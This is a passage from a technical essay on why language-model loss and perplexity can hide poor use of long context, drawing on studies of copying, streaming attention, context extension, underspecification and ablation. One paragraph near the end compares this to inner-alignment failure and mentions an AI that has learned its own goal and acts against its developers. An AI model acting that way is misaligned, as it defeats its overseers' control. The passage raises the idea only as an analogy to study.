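For example, suppose a model copies a string of 10,000 digits and gets one wrong. If it gives each of the other digits a probability of 0.999, the loss on each is about 0.0014 bits. A loss of 20 bits on the wrong digit adds only 0.002 bits to the average, bringing it to about 0.0034 bits per digit, a perplexity of 1.002. Yet if the digits encoded an account number or a program, that single mistake could make the copy useless.

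Veličković and colleagues derive a similar result for training. As strings get longer and the loss on the original string approaches zero, the gradient from the altered string, which the optimiser uses to update the parameters, also shrinks to zero. Training then does almost nothing to correct the mistake. This result holds in the limit of infinite length, so some gradient remains at any real length.

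How long the strings must be for the theorem to hold depends on δ, which nobody knows for a commercial model and could be so small that the result applies only to texts longer than any context window. The setting also differs slightly from ordinary training, because the theorem's loss is computed with the model predicting from its own earlier outputs instead of the true preceding digits.

### Copying experiments

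Veličković and colleagues tested whether the effect appears at practical lengths by comparing a string of all zeros with a string of zeros that ends in a single 1. They used a small transformer they had trained to copy strings of up to 16 digits, and Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose Google model with four billion parameters.

In both models, the output probabilities for the two strings grew closer as the strings got longer. The probability of copying the zeros stayed high at most lengths, while the probability of producing the final 1 fell sharply. The losses on the two strings converged over the same range. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its answer too early. Veličković and colleagues attribute this to language models' difficulty with counting.

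A long run of identical digits is unusual text and may particularly confuse a model that counts badly. The copying task is still a stricter test than one by Pasten and colleagues, because changing a digit in it changes the correct answer. They gave several language models 190 zeros and then altered some of them. In 100 attempts per model, changing one zero never changed the next digit the model produced. That isn't clearly a mistake, since most people would also continue such a string with a zero.

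In Pasten and colleagues' test, changing digits near the end of the string affected the models most, and changing digits near the beginning had almost no effect. When the team modified the attention formula to adjust to the length of the input, the models became much more sensitive to changes. The insensitivity therefore comes partly from the standard attention formula.

If a model samples from its probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable token, the conclusion holds only if the model is confident enough to copy the original string without random mistakes and the string is long enough for the altered version to produce nearly identical probabilities. The model will then probably output the original string when asked to copy the altered one. A less confident model is likely to make mistakes on both strings.

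### Confidence and accuracy

Averaging isn't the only reason why a lower loss can accompany a worse model. The penalty also depends on how confident a model is, even when there is only one token to predict. Veličković and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right on a fraction a of them, and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ. Its loss is

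loss = −a × log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) × log γ

The formula can rank models in a different order from their accuracy, as these four invented models illustrate:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0.88 bits |
| B | 80% | 95% | 0.92 bits |
| C | 90% | 60% | 0.80 bits |
| D | 85% | 80% | 0.62 bits |

Model B is right more often than A but has a higher loss, because each of its mistakes incurs a loss of 4.3 bits. At its level of confidence, B would need an accuracy of about 81 per cent to match A's loss. Model D is right less often than C but has a much lower loss, because C's confidence is too low. For a model that is right half the time, Veličković and colleagues find that many increases in confidence raise the loss unless accuracy also rises by more than five to ten percentage points. A completely confident model must always be right, because a single mistake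 would make its loss infinite.

Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the developer needs. Model B is overconfident, so someone who relies on its probabilities has good reason to prefer A, but a user who sees only the model's answer would be better off with B. In long-context tasks such as recalling a name or copying a clause, users usually see only the answer.

The mismatch between loss and accuracy was severe in an experiment on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so the model has to use the entire string. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 digits for 5,000 steps, saving and testing a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate. The correlation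 was positive on strings of 128 digits, where copies with lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the highest losses and was also one of the most confident.

Parity tolerates errors much less than ordinary prose does, and transformers are known to perform poorly on it when inputs are longer. The experiment is still relevant to context extension because it tests models on inputs longer than those they trained on. A ranking of models by loss that holds at familiar lengths may not hold on these longer inputs.

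Veličković and colleagues conclude that both averaging and the penalty formula cause problems. They note that LongPPL, a variant of perplexity that averages over only key tokens, should suffer less from the dilution.

### Good perplexity without the distant text

Some of the clearest evidence comes from systems that can't access distant text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced StreamingLLM, a method for keeping chatbots running through very long conversations without using more and more memory. It stores the keys and values of the first four tokens and of a fixed number of recent tokens, and discards everything between them.

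Xiao and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. When the model kept only the last 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158, so it had stopped working as a language model. When it kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. The content of the first four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. They explain that attention weights have to sum to one, so a model learns to put excess weight on the first tokens, and removing those tokens disrupts the whole calculation.

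Several families of models kept a stable perplexity over four million tokens of books, even though at any point they could attend to only the first four tokens and about one or two thousand recent ones. From the perplexity graph alone, a reader might conclude that the models could handle texts of four million tokens.

The results look very different on a recall test. Xiao and colleagues gave a long series of facts to a version of Llama 2 7B with a 32,000-token window and asked it about facts increasingly far back in the text. The table shows its accuracy under three limits on how many recent tokens it kept.

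| Distance to the answer | 2,044 recent tokens | 4,092 recent tokens | 16,380 recent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 tokens | 85.8% | 84.6% | 77.7% |
| 1,840 tokens | 75.3% | 77.2% | 73.8% |
| 2,300 tokens | 0% | 61.6% | 40.5% |
| 4,600 tokens | 0% | 0% | 46.9% |
| 13,800 tokens | 0% | 0% | 28.5% |
| 18,400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy fell to zero as soon as the answer left the stored text. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using StreamingLLM for summaries or questions about long documents. Even when the answer was still in the stored text, storing more context sometimes made recall worse. When the answer was 2,300 tokens back, the model did better with 4,092 recent tokens than with 16,380.

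Adding recent tokens didn't always improve perplexity either. For the ordinary Llama 2 7B, increasing the number from 1,020 to 2,044 lowered perplexity from 9.32 to 9.08, but increasing it again to 4,092 raised perplexity to 9.59. MPT-7B, which uses ALiBi, got slightly worse with each increase. These models may use their context poorly, so the figures don't measure how much an ideal predictor would gain from the discarded text. They do show that a model can have a respectable perplexity on a book without seeing most of it.

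### Gains from longer inputs that don't come from distant text

When perplexity improves with longer inputs, the cause may be something other than the use of distant text. Press and colleagues trained a model with ALiBi on sequences of 512 tokens from Wikipedia. Its perplexity was 19.73 when they tested it on separate chunks of 512 tokens and 18.40 with chunks of 3,072 tokens. This improvement does not by itself show that the model had learned to use text more than 512 tokens away.

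Press and colleagues then considered the start of each chunk. The first token has no preceding text and the next few have very little, so the model predicts them badly. They call this the "early token curse". In chunks of 1,000 tokens, 10 per cent of predictions have no more than 100 tokens of context, compared with 5 per cent in chunks of 2,000. Longer chunks therefore lower the average loss even if the model never uses more than the last few hundred tokens.

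Press and colleagues removed the effect by moving the window forward one token at a time, so that almost every prediction had a full window of preceding text. Perplexity was then 17.98 with a window of 512 tokens and 18.30 with 3,072, so the longer window, which had improved perplexity before, now made it slightly worse. They conclude that the model might not be using any text beyond the length it trained on.

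Training on longer sequences did lower the loss. A model trained on 3,072-token sequences had a perplexity of 16.96 when tested in the same careful way with a 3,072-token window. Its loss was about 0.08 bits per token lower than that of the 512-token model in the window that best suited that model. With two other position encodings, the differences were about 0.03 and 0.04 bits. Longer context therefore does reduce average loss, at least up to 3,000 tokens of Wikipedia, but the benefit is small and a careless test can exaggerate it.

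Extending a model's context can also preserve perplexity without enabling the model to retrieve distant information. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) tested YaRN, a popular method that slows some of RoPE's rotations. They applied it without further training to inputs up to twice the length the model had trained on. Perplexity stayed flat, but when they hid a fact far from the question, the model couldn't retrieve it. Its results closely matched those of a model whose input they had cut down to the training length.

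They attribute this to how YaRN treats different rotations. It leaves the fast ones almost unchanged, and attention mainly uses these to find tokens at particular nearby positions. It compresses the slow ones, which attention mainly uses to match tokens by content. This compression disturbs the match more at greater distances, so prediction from local text still works while long-range retrieval breaks down.

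YaRN doesn't always fail completely. On a small SmolLM model, it scored 48 per cent on a test of finding hidden facts, while the unmodified model scored zero. Developers also normally train a model on long documents after applying YaRN, and these tests omit that step. Gelberg and colleagues were promoting a competing method, DroPE, which removes the position encoding near the end of pretraining and then briefly continues training at the original length.

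In Gelberg and colleagues' comparison of DroPE with ordinary RoPE, both models had half a billion parameters and trained on the same 16 billion tokens. They reached the same perplexity at the training length, which gave no indication of how much they would differ in finding one particular hidden fact in an input twice as long. The DroPE model found it in 41.6 per cent of trials, while the RoPE model never did, and adding YaRN raised the RoPE model's score to only 0.5 per cent.

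## The case that the loss leaves open which model training finds

Gelberg and colleagues trained two models on the same text to the same perplexity, and only one of them could find a fact in an input twice the training length. A developer who saw only the perplexities would have had no reason to prefer that model. On the third view, this is normal, because many different models reach almost the same loss.

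On this view, a model can reach a good loss whether or not it uses distant text, so a developer who expects it to use distant text needs a reason beyond the loss.

### The set of nearly equal models

Let L* be the lowest loss that any model of a given design can reach, and let m be a small margin. The near-optimal set contains every model f whose loss satisfies

L(f) ≤ L* + m

An optimiser that responds only to the loss, and stops somewhere within the margin, could return any model in this set. Now let Q(f) be a quality that the model's builder needs. For example, Q could be the fraction of names last mentioned 80,000 tokens earlier that the model predicts correctly. The gap between what the optimiser finds and what the builder needs is the spread of Q across the set:

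gap = highest Q in the set − lowest Q in the set

The loss doesn't determine context use, because slightly better predictions elsewhere can make up for ignoring page 1. So models with equal loss can differ in Q, and the gap can be large even when the margin is small.

In the earlier example, distant text lowers the loss by five bits on one token in 1,000. A model that ignores all such text therefore has a loss 0.005 bits per token higher than an otherwise identical model that uses it perfectly. With a margin of 0.005 bits, both models are in the set, even though the model that uses distant text might correctly predict half of the tokens that depend on it and the other model almost none.

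A smaller margin excludes the worst models but can still admit poor ones:

| Margin (bits per token) | Largest share of dependent tokens for which a model in the set can ignore distant text |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 2% |
| 0 | 0% |

These figures assume that the best model uses distant text perfectly and that every dependent token gains the same five bits. The last row is the pretraining view's limit argument. At a positive margin, the gap shows the range of possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compare a training procedure's tendency to find some models rather than others to a prior probability distribution over the equally good models. A wide gap is harmless if training almost always finds a model near the top of it.

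### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) drew wide attention to this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These predictors may behave very differently on other data.

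Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. A standard model has two unknowns: the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease, and the average time D for which they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data therefore determine this difference but not β or D separately.

For instance, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the model's form was correct. Their forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

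They distinguish this from what they call a structural failure, in which the best predictor on the training data is unsuitable for the intended task. Their example is a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did help predict the diagnosis, so any well-trained system would have used them. Two systems trained the same way should share a structural failure, but they may differ in qualities that the objective does not determine.

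To look for such differences, the team trained groups of models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting parameters. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

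The team found similar variation in BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words. They pretrained it five times and adapted each copy 20 times to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on the ordinary test ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent, but the models differed considerably in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

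These experiments didn't involve long inputs, and BERT had only 340 million parameters, but the same method would work for context use. A developer could train several models that differ only in their random seed and compare how much each model's predictions change when the brother's name on page 1 changes. If the size of this change varied widely across models while their losses did not, that would show that the training procedure leaves context use underspecified.

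For long context, the gap has four sources: models near the minimum loss can still differ, training documents are too short, the optimiser's search is limited, and the architecture and optimiser are biased towards some solutions. Lowering the loss reduces only some of these.

### Slack near the minimum

The example with a margin of 0.005 bits depends on averaging, since rare tokens have little weight in the loss. Reizinger and colleagues show that slack can also arise because an entire kind of input is rare. They consider in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its input and then performs it on a new case. Xie and colleagues had earlier proved that an ideal predictor of a certain kind of artificial text learns this way if its input contains enough examples.

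Reizinger and colleagues construct a second predictor that differs from the first only on a few sequences that end in a long list of examples. On those sequences, it swaps the probabilities of the two most likely answers and therefore gets the answer wrong. Such sequences become extremely rare as the list grows, so the swap can add less than any chosen amount ε to the expected loss. Because ε limits the extra loss over the whole sequence, the result doesn't depend on averaging the loss over tokens.

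The proof shows that such a predictor exists, with a different one for each length of list, but it doesn't show that an optimiser would find one. A network would have to learn an exception for long lists of examples, which seems less natural than treating long and short lists alike.

There are also limits on how much two models with nearly minimal loss can differ. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that approximately minimising the loss is enough to make a model's text indistinguishable from the training text, over a window of k generated tokens, to any recurrent network of limited size. The paper also uses a simpler bound. If a model's loss is δ above the minimum, measured in natural logarithms per token, then for any test applied to k tokens,

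advantage ≤ √(k × δ / 2)

The advantage is the difference between how often the test accepts real text and how often it accepts the model's text. An extra loss of 0.005 bits per token is about 0.0035 nats. Over 100 tokens, the bound limits the advantage to about 0.42, so a test could still often tell the two kinds of text apart. Over 1,000 tokens, the bound exceeds one, the largest possible advantage, so it sets no limit. Guaranteeing an advantage below 0.1 over 1,000 tokens would require an extra loss of less than about 0.00003 bits per token. The bound therefore supports the pretraining view when the extra loss is very low, but still allows a large advantage at 0.005 bits per token.

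### Training documents too short to test the quality

Even at the exact minimum, where there is no slack, the loss doesn't determine behaviour that never affects it. For example, K2-V2's pretraining sequences were too short to test what the model would do with a name 80,000 tokens back. Longer sequences don't test this either if they are made up of unrelated short documents, because the earlier documents contain nothing about the current one.

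Reizinger and colleagues demonstrate this kind of gap with a simple language. Each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". Two rules describe the language: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. No training string begins with "abaa", because that breaks the second rule. A model given "abaa" could still follow the first rule by adding two b's, but the training loss is the same whether or not it does.

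They trained a small transformer on this language and gave it beginnings of eight letters that break the second rule. On average over 20 runs, it balanced the letters in 43.7 per cent of cases. They then trained two more models with an extra objective, which rewarded correct completions of such beginnings in one model and incorrect completions in the other. All three models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings, but how often they correctly completed the rule-breaking beginnings varied widely.

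More training on the same strings couldn't have produced a difference in loss between these models. For long context, the corresponding remedy is to include long documents in which distant text helps predict the next token, as developers try to do during context extension. The loss still doesn't test how a model handles contexts longer than those documents.

### Limits on the search

A model that uses distant text may be hard for the optimiser to find even if it has a lower loss. Researchers met this problem in recurrent networks, the main neural language models before transformers. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size internal state, so information from page 1 must pass through about 80,000 updates to reach page 200.

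Training has to trace this path in reverse. When the network gives "Anselm" a low probability on page 200, an algorithm called backpropagation through time works out how each earlier update contributed to the error. At each step back, it multiplies the error signal by a factor that depends on the network's weights and on how strongly its units respond. If the factor is 0.9, the signal falls to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps, which is known as the vanishing-gradient problem. If the factor is above one, the signal grows exponentially and training becomes unstable.

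*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) reviews Hochreiter's 1991 analysis of this problem. For the units commonly used at the time, the response part of the factor is at most 0.25, so the signal shrinks along any single path through the network where the weights are smaller than four. Larger weights don't generally help, because they push the units into a range where they respond even less.

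Their solution, the LSTM, has memory cells that hold a value from one step to the next unless new input changes it. An error signal inside a cell can therefore travel back indefinitely without shrinking. Other units, called gates, learn when to write to the cell and when to read from it.

One of their experiments closely resembles the problem of the brother's name. The training data was two 101-symbol sequences, identical except that one began and ended with x and the other began and ended with y. The network had to predict every next symbol, but only the last prediction required it to remember the first symbol, 100 steps earlier. Guessing between x and y would add one bit of loss at the last prediction, or an average of 0.01 bits per prediction, although the experiment used squared error.

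Ordinary recurrent networks trained by backpropagation through time never learned the task, even after five million sequences. LSTM networks learned it in all 18 trials, after 5,040 sequences on average. A closely related older method succeeded in up to 78 per cent of trials when the delay was four steps, but in none when it was ten. All these networks had the same data and objective, so the difference came from the architecture and how errors propagated through it.

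Backpropagation through time also requires a lot of memory, because the computer must store the network's activity at every step it will revisit. Developers therefore often send the error back only a fixed number of steps, which is called truncated backpropagation through time. With a limit of 1,000 steps, an error on page 200 can't change how the network stored the name on page 1. The network may still carry the name that far if it has learned a general method from shorter examples, and some recurrent networks have cells that track spans longer than the limit.

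Transformers mostly avoid this problem because attention connects page 200 directly to page 1. But truncation returns when developers process a long text in segments to save memory. *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts a version of Llama 2 7B to work this way. Each segment receives some keys and values from the segment before it and a selection of older ones. During training, errors travel back into the preceding segment but not into the older text.

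Shang and colleagues prove that truncated backpropagation computes the exact gradient of a modified objective, one that treats everything beyond the cut-off as fixed. Minimising this objective does not reward storing older text in a more useful form. Backpropagating through two segments instead of one made little difference to the average score on a collection of long-context tasks, which was 24.07 with two segments and 24.17 with one. Two segments did better on questions about a single document and worse on code. This is weak evidence about longer paths, since the comparison stops at two segments and the model had access to selected older text in both cases.

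### Preferences of the architecture and the optimiser

Even if training reaches the minimum loss, several models may have that same loss, so something else has to determine which one training returns. Researchers call the tendency to return some models rather than others an implicit or inductive bias. The architecture contributes to this bias directly. ALiBi, for example, favors nearby text by design.

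In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) studied what training contributes. Their models predicted missing tokens from the text on both sides. The team generated much of the training text from artificial sources with known probabilities, including a random grammar, so that they would know the lowest possible loss. They tested how well the models' internal representations transferred to new tasks, such as identifying parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

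They found three ways to produce models with almost the same loss but different results on these tasks:

- They continued training after the loss had stopped falling. Accuracy rose by a further 1.6 percentage points on one artificial dataset and by 4.0 points on another.
- They made the models larger. Models with between 9 million and 950 million parameters all had losses between 3.204 and 3.208 on the grammar dataset, but accuracy on one task rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent.
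- They changed the training method. One version included an extra objective that deliberately made the representations less useful while keeping the loss the same.

The comparison of training methods also included a hypothetical look-up table, which represents each sentence by the true probabilities of its tokens:

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
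| Training with the harmful extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy on both tasks. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the two trained models' losses differ by only about 0.003 bits per token.

The effect was smaller on real text. Two models trained on books had the same loss, but the one trained without two standard techniques for preventing overfitting scored 1.3 to 1.4 points lower on two language tasks. Liu and colleagues give no error ranges for these scores.

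The better models sat at flatter minima of the loss, meaning that small changes to their parameters raised the loss less. The team measured flatness by adding up the curvature of the loss in every direction (the trace of the Hessian matrix). On the grammar dataset, this sum was about 8 for the ordinary model and 19 for the one trained with the harmful objective.

Liu and colleagues also explain why training should favour flat minima. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model makes errors on each batch of examples, and the optimiser keeps adjusting the parameters slightly. These random adjustments are larger in directions where the loss curves more steeply. Over time, they move the model along the set of equally good minima towards flatter regions. Liu and colleagues prove this for a simple optimiser with very small steps, assuming the minima form a smooth connected surface.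 Most of their experiments used AdamW, a more complicated optimiser.

In one artificial case, flatness provably leads to a more useful model. A one-layer network had to fill in a missing bracket in a string with equal numbers of left and right brackets. It could do this by comparing the two totals or by memorising strings through random features. The flattest solution compares the totals, so it also works on new strings in which the brackets don't balance.

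None of these tasks requires text from thousands of tokens away, so the results don't show whether flat minima use distant context better. They show that training continues to select among models after their losses have become equal. Similar predictions also don't guarantee similar internal workings. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) studies a class of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Under a technical assumption, two such models with exactly the same probabilities have the same representations up to a linear transformation. But the paper constructs pairs with nearly the same probabilities and very different representations.

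### Structures used in unintended ways

A developer who gives a model a long context window or a memory cell intends it for a particular purpose. The essay *The optimizer won’t just guess your intended semantics* argues that an optimiser will by default use such a structure for something else. The essay is about building a model of the world that programmers can inspect, for example to find the part that represents diamonds.

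The essay considers a proposal for doing this with unlimited computing power. The programmer writes a simulation of quantum chemistry. An algorithm then searches only for the initial arrangement of the simulated particles and for rules that turn the simulation's state into predicted observations, instead of searching through every possible program. Since the programmer knows what the particles represent, they should be able to find the diamonds in the simulation.

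But the particles could also form a simulated computer that runs a different program. That program could predict the observations more efficiently because it doesn't have to represent everything in the same detail. The rules would then read the predictions from the computer's output. The search would have succeeded by its own standard, but the programmer would find a computer where they expected diamonds.

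Constraints might rule out this solution, but according to the essay, others would probably take its place, because far fewer arrangements seem to use the simulation as intended than use it in some other way. The essay's example of a structure restrictive enough to prevent misuse is the convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way. Long context has no obvious equivalent, because a model should ignore page 1 when predicting most tokens and use it when predicting a few.

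The essay also quotes a much older example from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who called it the "abuse problem". Early in training, a network can reduce its errors without remembering anything, so it tends to use its memory cells for something else, such as supplying a constant value to other units. Freeing the cells to store memories can take a long time. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber suggest adding a new cell only when the error stops falling, or setting the initial values so that some cells come into use later than others, neither of which changes the objective.

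The excess attention that Xiao and colleagues found on the first few tokens of a text is a similar case in current models.

An unintended use isn't always a problem for the builder, though. The essay notes that a later design removed about half of the LSTM's mechanisms and seemed to work about as well, so LSTMs may not work for the reasons their inventors gave. A programmer who wants to find diamonds in a simulation needs the model to represent them in a particular way, but a user who wants the right name on page 200 only needs the model to produce it. The argument therefore applies more strongly to inspecting a model's internals than to context use.

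Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, often draw a related distinction between failures of outer alignment, where the objective rewards the wrong thing, and failures of inner alignment, where training satisfies a suitable objective in an unintended way. Average loss resembles a flawed objective because it gives so little weight to distant text, while a model that reaches a low loss mainly through local text resembles an unintended solution. The analogy is limited because discussions of inner alignment often concern a system that has learned its own goal and may act against its developers in pursuit of it. A model that ignores page 1 lacks an ability, and has no competing goal that would lead it to resist learning to use distant text.

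### Whether the preferences help

The essay's counting argument assumes that an optimiser is likely to find the most common kind of solution, but an optimiser doesn't choose at random among near-optimal solutions. Liu and colleagues point out that a large network can reproduce any smaller one, such as by setting its extra parameters to zero. Training could therefore have produced a copy of the small model, but it found a model with the same loss that transferred better.

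Ordinary training also produced a better model than the changed methods they tried. On the grammar dataset, they got the worse model only by adding a harmful objective. Reizinger and colleagues' transformer often balanced the letters although nothing in training rewarded this, while an untrained network never did. In both studies, ordinary training favoured the more useful model.

The experiments with random seeds limit how far a developer can rely on this. D'Amour and colleagues added no harmful objective, and their models still varied in ways that ordinary accuracy didn't predict. A preference can be favourable on average but too weak to guarantee a good result in a particular run.

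It is also uncertain whether the preference extends to long context. In Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's experiment, ordinary recurrent networks strongly favoured recent symbols, and training never overcame this. Standard attention removes that obstacle, but Pasten and colleagues found that it tends to lose small changes in a long input. Flatter minima may favour general rules for retrieving names over memorised phrases, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

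D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for any behaviour that the ordinary evaluation doesn't guarantee, and designing training methods that favour models with that behaviour. Their results suggest that such methods need not worsen ordinary performance, since the near-optimal set may already contain a model with the behaviour. For long context, that model would use page 1 and have the same average loss as one that doesn't.

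## How much distant text helps to predict the next word

Training can teach a model to use distant text only if doing so lowers the loss. The examples so far have used invented figures, such as five bits on one token in 1,000. The true figure is the mutual information between the next token and the distant text, given the local text. Nobody can calculate it for real writing because the true probabilities are unknown. Researchers instead remove or alter part of a model's context and measure how much worse its predictions become.

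### Cutting context short and disturbing it

In the first method, truncation, a researcher lets a model see only the last n tokens and records how the loss changes as n increases. If the loss on page 200 of the novel keeps falling as the model gets ten, fifty and then 199 earlier pages, the model is gaining something from the early pages. If the loss stops falling, the early pages may contain nothing more that helps, or the model may be unable to use what they contain.

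The second method keeps the context at its full length but changes the distant part by shuffling its words, replacing it with another text or deleting some words. This can show what the model uses from distant text. If replacing page 1 raises the loss on page 200 but shuffling the words on page 1 does not, the model must depend on which words page 1 contains and not on their order.

A rise in loss is harder to interpret than no rise. A model trained on normal prose was not trained on shuffled pages, so it may predict badly because the input is strange rather than because information is missing. The rise is therefore an upper limit on how much the missing information helped the model predict. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a new model on disturbed text, though this takes much more computation.

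### Early results from LSTMs

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) applied both methods to LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They trained the networks on two small datasets, 0.9 million tokens of *Wall Street Journal* articles and 2.1 million tokens of Wikipedia.

Given only the last 150 tokens of a news article, the networks had a perplexity about 1 per cent higher than with all the preceding text. On Wikipedia, the difference reached the same level at 250 tokens. One per cent of perplexity is about 0.014 bits per token, so text more than a page back improved these networks' predictions very little. Changing the networks' size changed their perplexity but not this pattern. Sending errors back through more steps in training did not change the pattern either.

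The average hid large differences between words. Text more than 50 tokens back did not help to predict common words, while text more than 200 tokens back still helped to predict rarer ones. For words such as "the", only the last ten tokens mattered.

Khandelwal and colleagues then altered a 300-token context. Shuffling or reversing everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing it with random text raised the loss. They concluded that the networks retained only the rough topic of the distant text. For words that had appeared earlier, but only more than 50 tokens back, deleting the earlier occurrence harmed prediction less than deleting all the distant text. This supported their conclusion, since it meant the networks relied more on the general subject than on the word itself.

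### Transformers reading books

Attention gives a transformer direct access to earlier tokens, so we might expect it to do better. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested the Routing Transformer, a model with 490 million parameters that could take in 8,192 tokens. At the time, the model had the best published perplexity on PG-19, a collection of books from before 1919. They measured its loss on 220,000 tokens from 49 books, always near the end of the input, so that every prediction had about the same amount of text before it.

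Perplexity stopped improving once the model had about 2,000 tokens of context. Replacing up to 6,000 earlier tokens with part of another book made almost no difference, and shuffling them lowered perplexity slightly.

Some groups of tokens did benefit from text more than 2,000 tokens back:

- Rare tokens, which made up 9 per cent of the sample, had a perplexity of about 1,200 with 2,000 tokens of context and 1,180 with 5,000. That is a gain of about 0.02 bits on each rare token, or 0.002 bits averaged over the whole sample. With still more context, the gain disappeared.
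- Tokens that had last appeared between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens back made up 10 per cent of the sample. Their perplexity fell steadily all the way to 8,000 tokens. When Sun and colleagues deleted the earlier occurrences, it rose again.
- Later pieces of a split word, such as "cade" and "ro" in "Trocadero", improved up to 5,000 tokens.

The benefit came mostly from novels and other continuous narratives. It was smaller for magazines, collections and other works that don't run continuously, which made up more than half of the 49 books.

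Sun and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the test of changing "Anselm" to "Edmund". In a novel called *Keith of the Border*, the heading "Chapter IV" came 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When they changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10, which is over 14 bits if they used natural logarithms. So the model used distant text to count chapters, although the average over all tokens did not show this.

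In another experiment, Sun and colleagues pasted an exact copy of the passage to be predicted into the earlier text. The model predicted the passage almost perfectly when the copy was within 512 tokens, but it could not use a copy more than 2,000 tokens back, even though that copy contained everything it needed. Only two of the model's 22 layers could attend to tokens far away, and the others saw only nearby text. The flat perplexity curve therefore reflects this model's limits more than a lack of useful information in the distant text of books.

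### Retraining on disturbed text

O'Connor and Andreas (*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, 2021) trained new models on altered text, so that unfamiliar input could not explain their results. They also distinguished the information in a text from the part of it that a given kind of model can use. Their example is a scrambled ("hashed") version of a password. In principle, the hash narrows the password down to a few possibilities, but no known efficient method can recover the password from it. An ideal predictor could therefore use the hash to lower its loss, but a real model could not.

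They trained one model with 512 extra tokens of distant text, one without them, and one for each kind of disturbance. The share of usable information that a disturbance removes is then

share removed = (loss with disturbed text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the text − loss with intact text)

For example, suppose the loss is 4.10 bits without the distant text, 4.00 bits with it and 4.04 bits when that text is shuffled. Shuffling then removes 40 per cent of the usable information.

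The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. The table gives results for predictions up to 256 tokens after the end of the disturbed text and for those 256 to 512 tokens after it.

| Change to the distant text | Removed, up to 256 tokens after | Removed, 256 to 512 tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
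| Shuffle groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with earlier text from the same source | 55% | 69% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |

These results qualify the earlier finding that distant word order doesn't matter. Completely shuffling the distant words removed most of the usable information at the longer distance, while reordering the sentences removed little. The models evidently relied on which words were next to each other, but not on their position in the passage. Topic alone was also a poor substitute. Replacing the distant text with earlier text from the same source, which is usually about the same subject, removed more than half of the information.

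Names and quantities alone preserved 61 to 69 per cent of the usable information, and nouns alone preserved 80 per cent at the shorter distance. At the longer distance, models given only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predicted new text better than models given every word. Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that it helped by making the training text harder to memorise.

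These percentages are all shares of a small improvement. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4 per cent, or 0.06 bits per token. The models were also small, and "distant" here means at most about 1,000 tokens back, whereas Sun and colleagues counted text as distant only from about 2,000 tokens back.

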